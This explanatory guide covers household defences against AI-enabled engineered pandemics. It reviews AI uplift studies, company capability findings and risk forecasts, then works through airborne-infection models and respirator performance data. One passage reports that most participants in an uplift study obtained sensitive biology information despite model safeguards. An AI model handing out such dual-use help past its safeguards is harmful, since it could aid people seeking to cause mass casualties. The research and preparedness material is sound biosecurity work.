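# Household and individual protection against AI-enabled engineered pandemics

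## What AI changes about pandemic risk, and what a household can affect

Most past pandemics probably began when a microbe passed from animals to people. An engineered pandemic would begin with a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) that people had deliberately made or altered. None has occurred, as far as anyone knows. Biologists have discussed the possibility for decades, and were somewhat reassured that the work demands rare skill. That is less reassuring now, because large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer expert questions in biology and can coach a user through unfamiliar work.

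Preventing an AI-enabled engineered pandemic is mostly a job for governments, laboratories and AI companies. Households can prepare in case prevention fails. Their tools include respirators (masks that seal to the face and filter inhaled air), air filters, and stored food and medicine.

### How a respiratory pandemic spreads

An infected person breathes out tiny drops of fluid, and more of them when talking, singing or coughing. The largest fall to the ground within a metre or two. Smaller ones mix through the room and can float for hours, so a person can catch an airborne infection from someone at the far end of a room, or from someone who has already left it. Measles spreads this way, and so does the virus that causes COVID-19. Washing hands and wiping tables do little against a pathogen that travels mainly by air. Much of household protection therefore consists of cleaning the air in a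 room or filtering each breath.

How fast an infection spreads depends on its reproduction number. The basic reproduction number, written R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. Estimates usually run from 12 to 18 for measles and from 2 to 3 for the first strain of the COVID-19 virus. Immunity and precautions lower this number to an effective value, R. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. At an R of 3, one case leads to 3 new cases, then 9, then 27, and about 59,000 in the tenth round of infection. At an R of 0.9, the number of new cases falls to about a third of its starting level after ten rounds.

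R0 also gives a rough idea of how many people an unchecked epidemic reaches. In the simplest model, people mix at random and never change their behaviour, and the share z of the population that eventually catches the infection satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z). An R0 of 1.5 gives 58 per cent, an R0 of 2 gives 80 per cent and an R0 of 3 gives 94 per cent. Real epidemics usually reach fewer people in a single wave because frightened people keep apart, but no one can count on escaping infection by chance.

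The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die, including people whose infections were never recorded. For COVID-19 before vaccines, it was below 1 per cent in most countries and many times higher among old people. It is independent of R0, so a very contagious disease can be either mild or deadly.

The timing of symptoms also matters. In the 2003 SARS outbreak, patients became most infectious some days after they fell ill, so hospitals could stop the disease by isolating people who were visibly sick. Avoiding people who cough is not enough to protect against a disease like COVID-19, which people often spread in the day or two before their first symptoms and sometimes spread without ever feeling ill.

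### Randomised and observational evidence

Evidence about masks, filters and chatbots varies a good deal in quality. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign some participants to receive an intervention and others to go without it. With enough participants, the two groups resemble each other in everything else, so a difference in outcome is evidence that the intervention had an effect. In an observational study, researchers compare people who made their own choices. People who chose to wear masks in 2020 probably also avoided crowded bars, and either habit could have contributed to a lower infection rate among them. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they measured them.

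Randomised trials also have weaknesses. Participants may not wear the masks they are given, in which case the trial measures the effect of receiving a mask rather than wearing one. A trial can also miss a real effect if few people have the outcome. Researchers therefore report a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. A finding of "no significant difference" is informative if the interval is narrow, but readers can learn very little from it if the interval stretches from serious harm to large benefit. The interval in the main laboratory trial of AI assistance in biology is nearly that wide.

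### What AI adds to a person's abilities

Uplift is researchers' term for the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a working laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The only instruction participants received was safety training and a lesson in using AI models. They had goals, a stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts at five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus.

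Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This is a null result, but it rests on only nine successes. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

The intermediate results, however, lean in favor of AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. The AI group's trust in the models fell over the weeks, and both groups named YouTube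 as their most helpful resource.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, attributes part of the failure in the trial to the models, which often gave wrong advice. Many readers had taken the trial as proof that a lack of hands-on skill still keeps novices from a dangerous result. The researchers went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, including those for a task that began with a planning step requiring no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got that step right, but according to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

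If 12 in 29 were the true success rate for anyone with a sound plan, good advice might have about doubled the number who succeeded at that task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who spotted the right plan may also have been more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. So the trial is a fair record of what mid-2025 models did for beginners, but newer models have overtaken them, and the null result does not describe AI at the end of 2026.

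AI had already greatly improved novices' performance on biology work done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only internet access on three of the four sets the experts had attempted. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

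*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews this literature and concludes that AI uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks, not physical ones. That is a reasonable summary of the published studies, but they lag behind the latest AI models because a laboratory trial takes months to run and longer to publish.

Most of the evidence about the newest models comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to produce a known weapon. It passes the higher one if it can stand in for the few world-class specialists needed to produce a new kind of weapon. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Anthropic states that the lower capability is present.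 But in the detailed chapter, it says that the question is hard to settle with full confidence and that it treats the model as past the threshold out of caution.

Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold. Biology experts who tried it gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Its plans were optimistic and some figures were guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught these errors, while others carried them forward, so the errors limit a beginner more than someone with training. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) covers the company's announcement that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons work.

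The November models scored higher than earlier ones in testing but were still judged to be below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which teams wrote research plans with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the higher threshold, but doubts that this kind of testing will give warning before a later model crosses it.

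OpenAI reported something similar about GPT-6.2 Astra. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two pandemic scientists whom the company invited to probe an unrestricted version for new ideas about biological threats. They found it weak at combining known concepts into anything novel. They were told to ask short, open-ended questions, as a person without special knowledge might, so the finding is less informative about what a specialist could get from the model.

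AI companies also restrict access to their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a public version with strong biology safeguards and a version with looser ones that vetted organisations can apply to use. It is hard for outsiders to measure how much such controls reduce the danger.

### Expert forecasts

Uplift studies measure skill, not the chance of a pandemic, which also depends on how many people would want to cause one and how often they would fail. The only estimates of that chance are judgements. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline at 0.3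 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If those annual rates held for ten years, the cumulative risk would be about 3 per cent and 14 per cent respectively.

The condition behind the higher figure now looks much less hypothetical. Anthropic reports that its September model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical laboratory questions, while experts averaged 0.221. The gap is wide, although the comparison is with an average expert rather than a top team.

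*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead uses a simple model, built from historical cases, expert opinion and base rates, that covers only epidemics caused by a lone attacker. The estimated annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent if AI enables many more science graduates to produce a moderately complex pathogen and also helps them plan. The paper equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

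In both estimates, the risk increases roughly five- to sevenfold from a small base. I would not rely heavily on either.

The experts' estimates can't be checked against a past engineered pandemic, because there hasn't been one, and a median doesn't show how widely the experts disagree. The threshold of 100,000 deaths also includes events far milder than COVID-19. Households have reason to care about natural pandemics too, since the same respirators and stored food are useful in both.

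### Three scenarios from RAND

How bad an engineered pandemic could be is a separate question from how likely it is. In the RAND report *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) set out three severe test cases. Each assumes an airborne pathogen that kills everyone it infects. They are not confident such a pathogen could exist, but they reason that defences that hold in these cases should hold in milder ones.

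In the fast scenario, a lethal infection spreads from person to person faster than anyone can produce vaccines or equipment. Patel and colleagues use the growth rate of COVID-19 in China's Hubei province after the lockdown of January 2020, when infections doubled every 3.43 days, to estimate when half of America's roughly 16 million vital workers would have been infected. These are the people who must leave home to keep food, water, power and medicine flowing. Going from one infection to 8 million takes about 23 doublings, or 79 days. Even an ambitious vaccine programme would need 130 days from the first recognised death. At that growth rate, only about one vital worker in 860 would have been infected a month before the halfway point, so people who wait until the danger is obvious have little time left to buy anything.

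In the silent scenario, the pathogen infects much of the population before anyone looks ill, so people who own respirators would not know to wear them. Patel and colleagues propose surveillance that works without knowing which pathogen to look for, using sewage from ten major airports and nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Households can't build such a system themselves, but they would depend on its warning.

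In the saturating scenario, a pathogen persists and multiplies in the environment. Avoiding other people is not enough, because the outdoor air itself is dangerous. Patel and colleagues consider two defences, shelters supplied with filtered air and suits that enclose the whole body, and mainly recommend building and testing prototypes.

All three cases assume an almost ideal public response, in which governments act at once, people stay at home and food is delivered to their doors. A household has less reason to assume that food will be delivered. If the people who run power stations and drive lorries stop work because they are sick, frightened or caring for relatives, a family that avoids infection can still run short of water or insulin.

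### What a household can change

A household can do little to prevent a pandemic from starting, because it does not set the safeguards on AI models, control laboratory supplies or run disease surveillance. Once a pandemic has begun, a household can lower its members' chances of being infected, dying or going without food, water, medicine or other essentials. Physical measures such as filters suit this purpose because they can work before the pathogen is identified.

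A measure gives meaningful protection if it lowers one of those chances by enough, in absolute terms, to justify its cost and trouble. Suppose a set of precautions cuts a person's chance of infection during a pandemic from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. If the infection fatality rate is 2 per cent, the chance of dying falls from 1.2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, a reduction of 1 in 125. If the rate is 0.05 per cent, the reduction is 1 in 5,000. The relative reduction is two-thirds in both cases, but a year of discomfort might be worthwhile in the first and not in the second.

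The value of buying protection in advance also depends on the chance that the pandemic happens. If a pandemic of the deadlier kind had a 1 per cent chance of starting each year (an illustrative figure, not a forecast), the gain of 1 in 125 would become 1 in 12,500 a year, or about 1 in 1,250 over a decade. That is small, but people pay for smoke alarms and seat belts to protect against risks that are also small in any one year. The annual chance is the least certain number in this calculation. It no longer matters once an outbreak has started, when the decision to wear a respirator already at home depends on the fatality rate and how widespread infection is.

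## How to calculate protection from an airborne pathogen

A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how far a precaution lowers a person's chance of infection by an airborne pathogen. It works out how much pathogen an infected person breathes out, how much builds up in the room, how much another person inhales, and how likely that amount is to cause infection.

Engineers call this the Wells–Riley model. William Wells introduced its unit of infectious dose in 1955, and *Airborne spread of measles in a suburban elementary school* (1978) applied the model to an outbreak in upstate New York. One girl in second grade had infected 28 others in 14 classrooms, although 97 per cent of the school's children had received a measles vaccine. The researchers used the model to divide the risk between shared classrooms, school buses and air recirculated by the ventilation system.

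### How much a person inhales

Imagine that an infected person stays in a closed room and releases pathogen into the air at a steady rate, E. Some of it leaves again. Fresh air pushes it out, particles settle on the floor, microbes die, and a filter or germicidal lamp may remove more. Each of these processes takes away a proportion of whatever is floating, so the more pathogen there is in the air, the more they remove. If n is the amount in the air and λ is the combined removal rate per hour, then

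change in n per hour = E − λn

At first n is small and the room fills up. Removal grows along with n until it equals emission, and from then on n stays level. At that point E = λn, so n = E/λ. Dividing by the room's volume V gives the steady concentration, E/(λV). Someone who breathes b cubic metres of this air an hour for t hours inhales

dose = (E × b × t) / (λ × V)

The unit of λ is the equivalent air change per hour, or eACH, which counts a filter or lamp as if it supplied fresh air. Clean air mixes with the old, so one eACH clears only about 63 per cent of airborne pathogen in an hour, two clear 86 per cent and three clear 95 per cent, as Patel and colleagues note in the RAND report. Rates from different sources can be added together. An air filter's contribution is its clean air delivery rate (CADR), the volume of particle-free air it supplies per hour, divided by the volume of the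 room.

At 1.5 eACH, a room takes two hours to reach 95 per cent of its steady pathogen level. At 11.5 eACH, it takes about 16 minutes. This delay makes little difference for long stays but matters for short visits, so *An estimation of airborne SARS-CoV-2 infection transmission risk*, a study of New York nail salons, used a separate formula for customers who come and go.

Air also takes time to clear after an infected person leaves. *Airborne transmission of measles in a physician's office* (1985) describes three children who caught measles despite arriving 60 to 75 minutes after the infectious child had left. At 1.5 eACH, 15 to 22 per cent of the pathogen would still have been in the air when they arrived. At 11.5 eACH, 0.001 per cent would have remained after an hour.

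A respirator cleans the air its wearer breathes, but not the rest of the air in the room. Its inward protection factor is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside. According to *Respiratory protective equipment at work* (2013), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), someone who properly uses equipment with an assigned factor of 10 breathes in a tenth or less of the hazardous substance in the surrounding air.

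The outward protection factor applies when the infected person wears the mask. If a fiftieth of the particles they breathe out escapes into the room, the outward factor is 50. Masking the infected person is a form of source control and protects everyone else present. Many respirators have a valve that lets exhaled air out unfiltered, so they protect other people much less than they protect the wearer.

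With both factors included, the formula becomes

dose = (E × b × t) / (λ × V × inward factor × outward factor)

Doubling anything on the bottom line halves the dose, as does halving the time spent in the room.

### From dose to chance of infection

Suppose a person inhales N infectious particles, and each independently has the same tiny chance p of starting an infection. The chance of escaping one particle is 1 − p, and the chance of escaping all of them is (1 − p)^N. When p is small, this is very nearly e^(−pN), so the chance of infection is about 1 − e^(−pN).

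The product pN is the dose in units called quanta, which gives the model's second formula:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−dose)

At a dose of one quantum, the probability of infection is 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. *COVID-19 Contagion Risk Estimation Model for Indoor Environments* accordingly defines a quantum as the dose that infects 63 per cent of susceptible people. (The 63 per cent figure for one air change comes from the same mathematics.) A quantum could be a single bacterium or thousands of virus particles. Smaller doses can still infect people. A tenth of a quantum infects about one person in ten, and two quanta leave about one in seven uninfected.

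The derivation assumes that the particles act independently. Most models also assume that each droplet carries at most one copy of the pathogen. *Risk assessment for airborne disease transmission by poly-pathogen aerosols* (2020) drops the second assumption, because copies that share a droplet reach the lungs together or not at all.

### A sickroom with and without a filter

A bedroom of 30 m³, roughly 3.5 metres square, with a removal rate of 1.5 per hour gets the equivalent of 45 m³ of clean air an hour. If the patient emits 45 quanta an hour, the concentration settles at one quantum per cubic metre. A relative who sits there for three hours, breathing 1 m³ an hour, inhales 3 quanta and has a 95 per cent chance of infection.

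An air filter that delivers 300 m³ an hour adds 10 air changes an hour to the 30 m³ room. This raises the removal rate from 1.5 to 11.5 and cuts the dose 7.7-fold, to 0.39. The chance of infection falls only about threefold, to 32 per cent, because the original dose was three times what it takes to infect most people, and much of the reduction only removed the excess.

The table gives the chance of infection for three starting doses, with the same filter and a respirator that has a protection factor of 10.

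| Protection | Starting dose 0.3 | Starting dose 3 | Starting dose 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Filter | 4% | 32% | 98% |
| Respirator | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| Filter and respirator | 0.4% | 4% | 32% |

At a starting dose of 30, a person who tried either measure alone would conclude that it did nothing, even though it removed most of the pathogen. Using both brings the risk down to a third. At a starting dose of 0.3, either measure alone removes most of the risk, and adding the other lowers it by only a few more percentage points.

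*The relative efficacy of respirators and room ventilation in preventing occupational tuberculosis* (1998) examined this trade-off by adding respirator leakage to the model, with three levels of infectiousness and a ten-hour exposure. It concluded that respirators matter relatively less as ventilation improves. The table shows the same pattern in percentage points at a starting dose of 3, where the respirator lowers the risk of infection by 69 points without the filter and 28 with it. At a starting dose of 30 the pattern reverses, and the respirator lowers the risk by about 5 points without the filter and 66 with it. For tuberculosis, the study concluded that fairly simple respirators and modest ventilation could probably lower the risk considerably, and that more concentrated aerosols might require better respirators.

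I chose 45 quanta an hour to keep the sums simple, but some patients emit far more. The child in the physician's office emitted an estimated 144 quanta a minute, or 8,640 an hour. At that rate, a relative with no immunity would inhale 576 quanta in three hours in the same bedroom. The filter and the tenfold respirator together would reduce that to 7.5, and infection would still be near-certain. Replacing the tenfold respirator with one that has a protection factor of 200 would reduce the dose to 0.38, a 31 per cent chance of infection, provided the relative never lifted it to drink.

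### Time without the respirator

That proviso is demanding. Let P be the protection factor while the respirator is on, and u the share of the exposure during which it is off. For that share the person inhales the room's air at full strength, and for the rest they inhale 1/P of it. Their intake, as a fraction of what an unprotected person would inhale, is u + (1 − u)/P. The effective protection factor is the inverse:

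effective factor = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/P)

With P at 200 and u at 10 per cent, or six minutes in each hour, the effective factor is only 9.6, because nearly all of the remaining dose arrives in those six minutes. With P at 10 and the same lapses, the effective factor is 5.3. Raising P twentyfold therefore gives less than twice the protection in use.

The effective protection factor cannot exceed 1/u, where u is the fraction of exposure time spent unmasked, no matter how good the respirator is. Someone who shares the same air as a sick relative all day and takes the mask off for eight hours of sleep gets a factor of at most 3, so sleeping in another room would help more than buying a better mask.

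*Error Analysis in Assessing Respirator Protection Factors* (Popendorf, 1995) derived this relationship for industrial workers. Over four hours, a mask with a protection factor of 1,000 loses a quarter of its protection if it is off for about five seconds, while a mask with a factor of 10 loses a quarter if it is off for nearly nine minutes.

The formula assumes that the air is equally dirty whether the mask is on or off. Popendorf also calculated the effect of removing it only in cleaner air, and used the result to explain a measurement from coal mines. Miners reportedly wore their masks about half the time, which should have capped the effective factor at 2, but the measured average was 3.2. The most likely explanation is that they wore them where the dust was worst. Popendorf estimated that the masks themselves had a factor between 3.6 and 5.7.

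Like the miners, a household can take respirator breaks in cleaner air. Suppose the relative in the earlier example wears a respirator with a factor of 200 in the sickroom, and takes it off for 10 per cent of the time in another room where the air is 7.7 times cleaner. The effective factor rises from 9.6 to about 52. People will take breaks anyway, and HSE recommends wearing unpowered tight-fitting masks for less than an hour at a time, because people who become uncomfortable tend to loosen or remove them while still in the contaminated air.

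### Small risks over many days

A pandemic may require months of precautions. If the chance of infection is r each day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one infection over 180 days is 1 − (1 − r)^180. A daily risk of 1 per cent therefore gives an 84 per cent chance of infection over that period, and a daily risk of 0.1 per cent gives 16 per cent. Keeping the total under 5 per cent requires a daily risk of about 1 in 3,500, which is too small for anyone to notice from experience. A person could take inadequate precautions for weeks, stay well, and wrongly conclude that the precautions were working.

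The risk on most days depends mainly on whether an infectious person is in the room. Suppose one is present on one day in a hundred, and each such day brings a starting dose of 3. Over 180 days, the chance of infection is 82 per cent with no protection, 44 per cent with the filter alone, and 7 per cent with the filter and a respirator that cuts the dose tenfold.

Doses add up across days as well as within a day. One unprotected hour that delivers a full quantum carries as much risk as 100 days at a hundredth of a quantum per day. A household that is careful at work and in shops can therefore get as large a dose from one crowded dinner as from months of work and shopping.

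### RAND's requirement for a severe case

Patel and colleagues used the same model to ask what would protect vital workers in their fast scenario. They capped each worker's intake over the whole outbreak at one infectious dose and solved for the protection needed. Their answer was that

inward factor × outward factor × removal rate ≥ 100,000 per hour

The figure combines severe assumptions about the pathogen with a heavy workload. It covers an emergency responder who spends 100 hours in crowded spaces with one infectious person for every 10 m³ of air, or a hospital worker who spends 1,000 hours where there is one for every 100 m³. Inward and outward factors of 200 each, with 2.5 eACH, meet the figure exactly. Patel and colleagues take the inward factor from tests of reusable half-masks and assume that the same masks would filter exhaled breath equally well without an exhalation valve. They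 rounded many inputs to the nearest power of ten, so 2.5 eACH is a rough guide.

Most of the protection comes from the respirators, and the calculation assumes that workers never take them off in the workplace and that they eat, drink and sleep outside or at home. If each worker instead went without a respirator for 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, both factors would drop from 200 to 9.6, and the product would fall from 100,000 to about 230. Making up the difference with cleaner air would take more than 1,000 air changes an hour, which no room could provide. If everyone unmasked together at lunch, protection would fall further, because people would be emitting and inhaling without protection at the same time.

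If one infectious dose means one quantum, workers whose average dose equals the cap still have a 63 per cent chance of infection. Lowering that chance to 5 per cent would raise the requirement to about 2 million per hour. However, the goal of the RAND analysis was to keep more than half of vital workers able to work, and most of them would have less exposure than those in the two examples.

The protection required is proportional to exposure, so a household may need much less. The relative who spends three hours in the sickroom has a hundredth of the exposure that RAND allowed for and would need 1,000 per hour. An inward factor of 200 and 11.5 eACH provide 2,300 per hour without a mask on the patient. Three hours a day for two weeks would raise the requirement to 14,000 per hour, which the relative could meet only if the patient also wore a mask with an outward factor of about 6 or more.

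In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025), ALLFED, a charity that plans for global catastrophes, cites a separate analysis that reached a similar conclusion. It found that disposable N95 respirators would not keep indoor workers safe in a pandemic as transmissible as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza, and that these workers would need reusable or powered respirators.

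### Where the model goes wrong

The formulas assume that the air in a room is well mixed, with the same concentration of pathogen everywhere. According to *Predicting the Spatially Varying Infection Risk in Indoor Spaces* (2020), this implies that everyone in the room is equally likely to be infected. Real rooms have air currents and stagnant corners, so a filter behind a sofa may keep drawing in air it has just cleaned while the far side of the room stays dirty. The filter's rated output then overstates how well it protects people there.

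Close contact is the more serious problem for a household. The patient in the example breathes out 45 quanta an hour in about 1 m³ of air, so undiluted breath contains 45 quanta per cubic metre, against an average of one for the room. If a relative leans in and inhales air that is one-tenth fresh breath and nine-tenths room air, the concentration is about 5.4 quanta per cubic metre. Turning on the filter cleans the room air but not the fresh breath, so the concentration falls only to 4.6. That reduces the relative's dose by 15 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for someone sitting across the room. A respirator on either person works as well up close as it does across the room. *Face-masks save us from SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (2021) describes a common way to account for close contact, which is to split the room into a near field around the infected person and a far field beyond it.

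Emission also differs greatly between people. *Predictive and retrospective modelling of airborne infection risk using monitored carbon dioxide* (2020) notes that the quantum rate varies with the disease, the activity and the individual, and that estimates from superspreading events give high values of risk. Using an average dose can therefore overstate the risk. Suppose nine patients in ten would give their carer a dose of 0.3 and the tenth a dose of 30. The average dose is about 3.3, and if every carer received it, the risk would be 96 per cent. The true average risk is 33 per cent, and the filter lowers it to 13 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from the one patient in ten whose emission is too high for the filter alone to control.

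The largest gap in the model is the dose. Researchers usually infer quanta from outbreaks, by calculating what emission rate would explain the number of people who fell ill, rather than counting them in the air. *Relating quanta conservation and compartmental epidemiological models of airborne disease outbreaks* explains that this avoids having to measure separately how much pathogen people inhale and how their bodies respond. But the inferred rate also includes the effects of other conditions that influenced infection during the outbreak. *Preventing Airborne Disease Transmission*, a review of hospital ventilation, notes that the original equation has no term for microbes dying in the air because the quantum rate already includes that loss. Someone who uses an inferred rate and adds a term for decay may therefore count the loss twice.

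Even for COVID-19, the dose that causes infection was highly uncertain. *On the Utility of a Well-Mixed Model for Predicting Disease Transmission* (2021) cites a tenfold range, from 100 to 1,000 inhaled particles. A tenfold difference in dose separates neighbouring columns in the table, where the unprotected risk is 26 per cent in one and 95 per cent in the next. For a new pathogen, nobody would have even that range until investigators had studied the first outbreaks.

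A household that buys equipment beforehand can therefore estimate roughly by what factor it will cut its dose, but it can't estimate its chance of infection. The 7.7-fold reduction depends on the size of the bedroom, the output of the filter and the removal rate without the filter. The removal rate without the filter differs between pathogens because it includes settling and the death of microbes in the air. If a pathogen died fast enough to raise that rate from 1.5 to 3 per hour, the same filter would cut the dose only 4.3-fold. Whether the reduction is enough depends on the starting dose, which is a reason to combine measures whose reductions multiply rather than rely on one that looks sufficient for an average case.

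## How well reusable respirators seal and filter

RAND based its requirement for vital workers on reusable half-masks with a protection factor of 200. American workplace rules assign the same kind of mask a factor of 10. Both figures come from measurements of people wearing masks, and they differ largely because of how well the masks fitted.

### Types of mask

A cloth or surgical mask rests loosely on the face, so much of each breath flows around its edges. A disposable respirator (an N95 in America or the similar FFP2 in Europe) is made almost entirely of filter material. Head straps and, on most models, a bendable nose clip hold it against the skin.

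An elastomeric respirator has a rubber or silicone facepiece with replaceable filters. The half-face version covers the nose, mouth and chin, and the full-face version adds a window that protects the eyes. In a powered respirator, a battery-driven fan blows filtered air into a mask or hood, so air mostly leaks outward.

The US workplace safety regulator OSHA's *Assigned Protection Factors* (2006) gives both disposable and elastomeric half-masks a protection factor of 10. Virginia Tech's *Assigned Protection Factors (APF)* (2024) lists 50 for full-face masks and 25 to 1,000 for powered respirators, depending on the hood or facepiece.

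Loose masks protect much less than tight-fitting ones. *A systematic review of passing fit testing of the masks and respirators* (Fakherpour, Jahangiri and Jansz, 2023) covers 137 studies of fit. In one of them, the average protection factor was 1.4 for a two-layer cloth mask, 2.3 for a disposable procedure mask and 166 for an N95. The KN95, the Chinese counterpart of the N95, often hangs from ear loops and averaged only 6.

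### How fibres catch particles

A respirator filter traps particles when they touch its fibres and stick, even though the gaps between the fibres are much wider than a virus. Air bends around each fibre. Particles larger than about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) are too heavy to follow the bend, so they run into the fibre. Particles smaller than about 0.1 micrometres are so light that air molecules knock them about, which carries many of them into a fibre. Those in between follow the air more closely, so more of them get through.

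Particles of around 0.3 micrometres are the hardest for plain fibres to catch. Many modern filters also carry an electric charge that attracts particles, which makes the hardest size to catch smaller. *Comparison of Simulated Workplace Protection Factors Offered by N95 and P100* (He, Vo and colleagues, 2015) puts that size mostly between 0.03 and 0.1 micrometres for charged filters. *Particle Size-Selective Assessment of Protection of European Standard FFP Respirators* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2016) tested disposable respirators on people and found the least protection against particles between 0.26 and 0.38 micrometres. Exhaled virus travels in droplets of many sizes, most of which are easier to catch.

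American filter ratings combine a letter and a number. According to *Elastomeric respirators are safer and more sustainable alternatives to disposable N95 masks*, a filter rated 95 stops 95 per cent of particles down to 0.3 micrometres, and one rated 100 stops 99.97 per cent. The letter shows resistance to oil mist, from N for none to P for oil-proof, which matters in a workshop but not in a sickroom. Neither an N95 nor a P100 rating guarantees that a mask will seal to a particular face.

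### Leaks and filters

Particles reach the wearer through the filter and through gaps around the respirator's edge. If an N95 filter let through the full 5 per cent that its rating allows, the protection factor could not exceed 20 even with a perfect seal. Filters usually let through less than 5 per cent in use, partly because certifiers test them with air flowing faster than most people breathe.

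He and colleagues measured how much better. They had 25 people wear eight models of respirator in a chamber of salt particles, on three separate visits. Everyone had first passed a fit test in each model. The volunteers breathed deeply, turned their heads, bent over and made scooping motions while instruments compared the air inside and outside the mask. For particles of 0.1 to 0.4 micrometres, the two half-face elastomerics with N95 filters had average factors of 188 and 218. The two with P100 filters averaged 7,692 and 5,977. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high readings.)

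About 0.5 per cent of particles got in with N95 filters and less than 0.02 per cent with P100 filters, so nearly all the particles that entered the N95 versions probably came through the filter. For people with a good seal, switching from N95 to P100 filters improved protection 27-fold in one manufacturer's masks and 41-fold in the other's.

For people who have not passed a fit test, leaks usually matter more than filtration. In *Comparison of Performance of Three Different Types of Respiratory Protection Devices*, Lawrence, Duling and colleagues (2006) tested 36 models on panels of 25 people. They chose sizes from face measurements and had each person put on the same mask six times. The table includes everyone, even people whose masks fitted badly.

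| Mask | Average factor | Factor that about 95% of wearings exceeded | Wearings with a factor above 10 | Particle-counting fit tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.3% | not tested |
| Disposable N95 | 21 | 3.3 | 74% | 22% |
| Elastomeric with N95 filters | 36 | 7.3 | 92% | 61% |

At a factor of 7.3, about 14 per cent of particles get inside the mask. The filter accounts for at most 5 percentage points of that, and probably less than one. A P100 filter would therefore help this wearer little, while a better-fitting mask could reduce the dose several-fold.

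The elastomerics' advantage came largely from fitting more people. Among those who passed the particle-counting test, the factor exceeded 13 for elastomerics and 20.5 for disposables in about 95 per cent of wearings. Average factors for the 15 elastomeric models ranged from 22 to 161, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice between disposable and reusable.

### Why 10 and 200 can both be right

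The assigned factor is the protection that OSHA expects a class of respirator to provide in a workplace with proper training and fit testing. The figure for half-masks dates from 1965, when the US Bureau of Mines based its protection factors on tests of six men. By 2006, OSHA's analysis drew on 1,339 workplace measurements. The factor is used as a minimum. Lawrence and colleagues, for example, call a fit adequate if the wearer gets a factor of at least 10 in 95 per cent of wearings.

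He and colleagues reported averages for people who had all passed a fit test and were doing set exercises in a laboratory. They expected lower protection in real workplaces, where people work harder. Even the low end of their laboratory results was above the floor. For particles below 0.1 micrometres, about 95 per cent of wearings gave a protection factor above 41 in one N95 elastomeric and above 111 in the other.

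Experience with powered respirators supports that caution. American guidance from 1978 assigned them a protection factor of 1,000, but two government researchers later measured factors of only 16 to 215 on workers bagging silica. A 1987 revision cut the assigned factor to 50 for tight-fitting models. *Powered Air Purifying Respirators (PAPRs) for Protection from Respirable Dust* describes a Japanese workplace study that measured factors from 16 to 993, with an average of 117.

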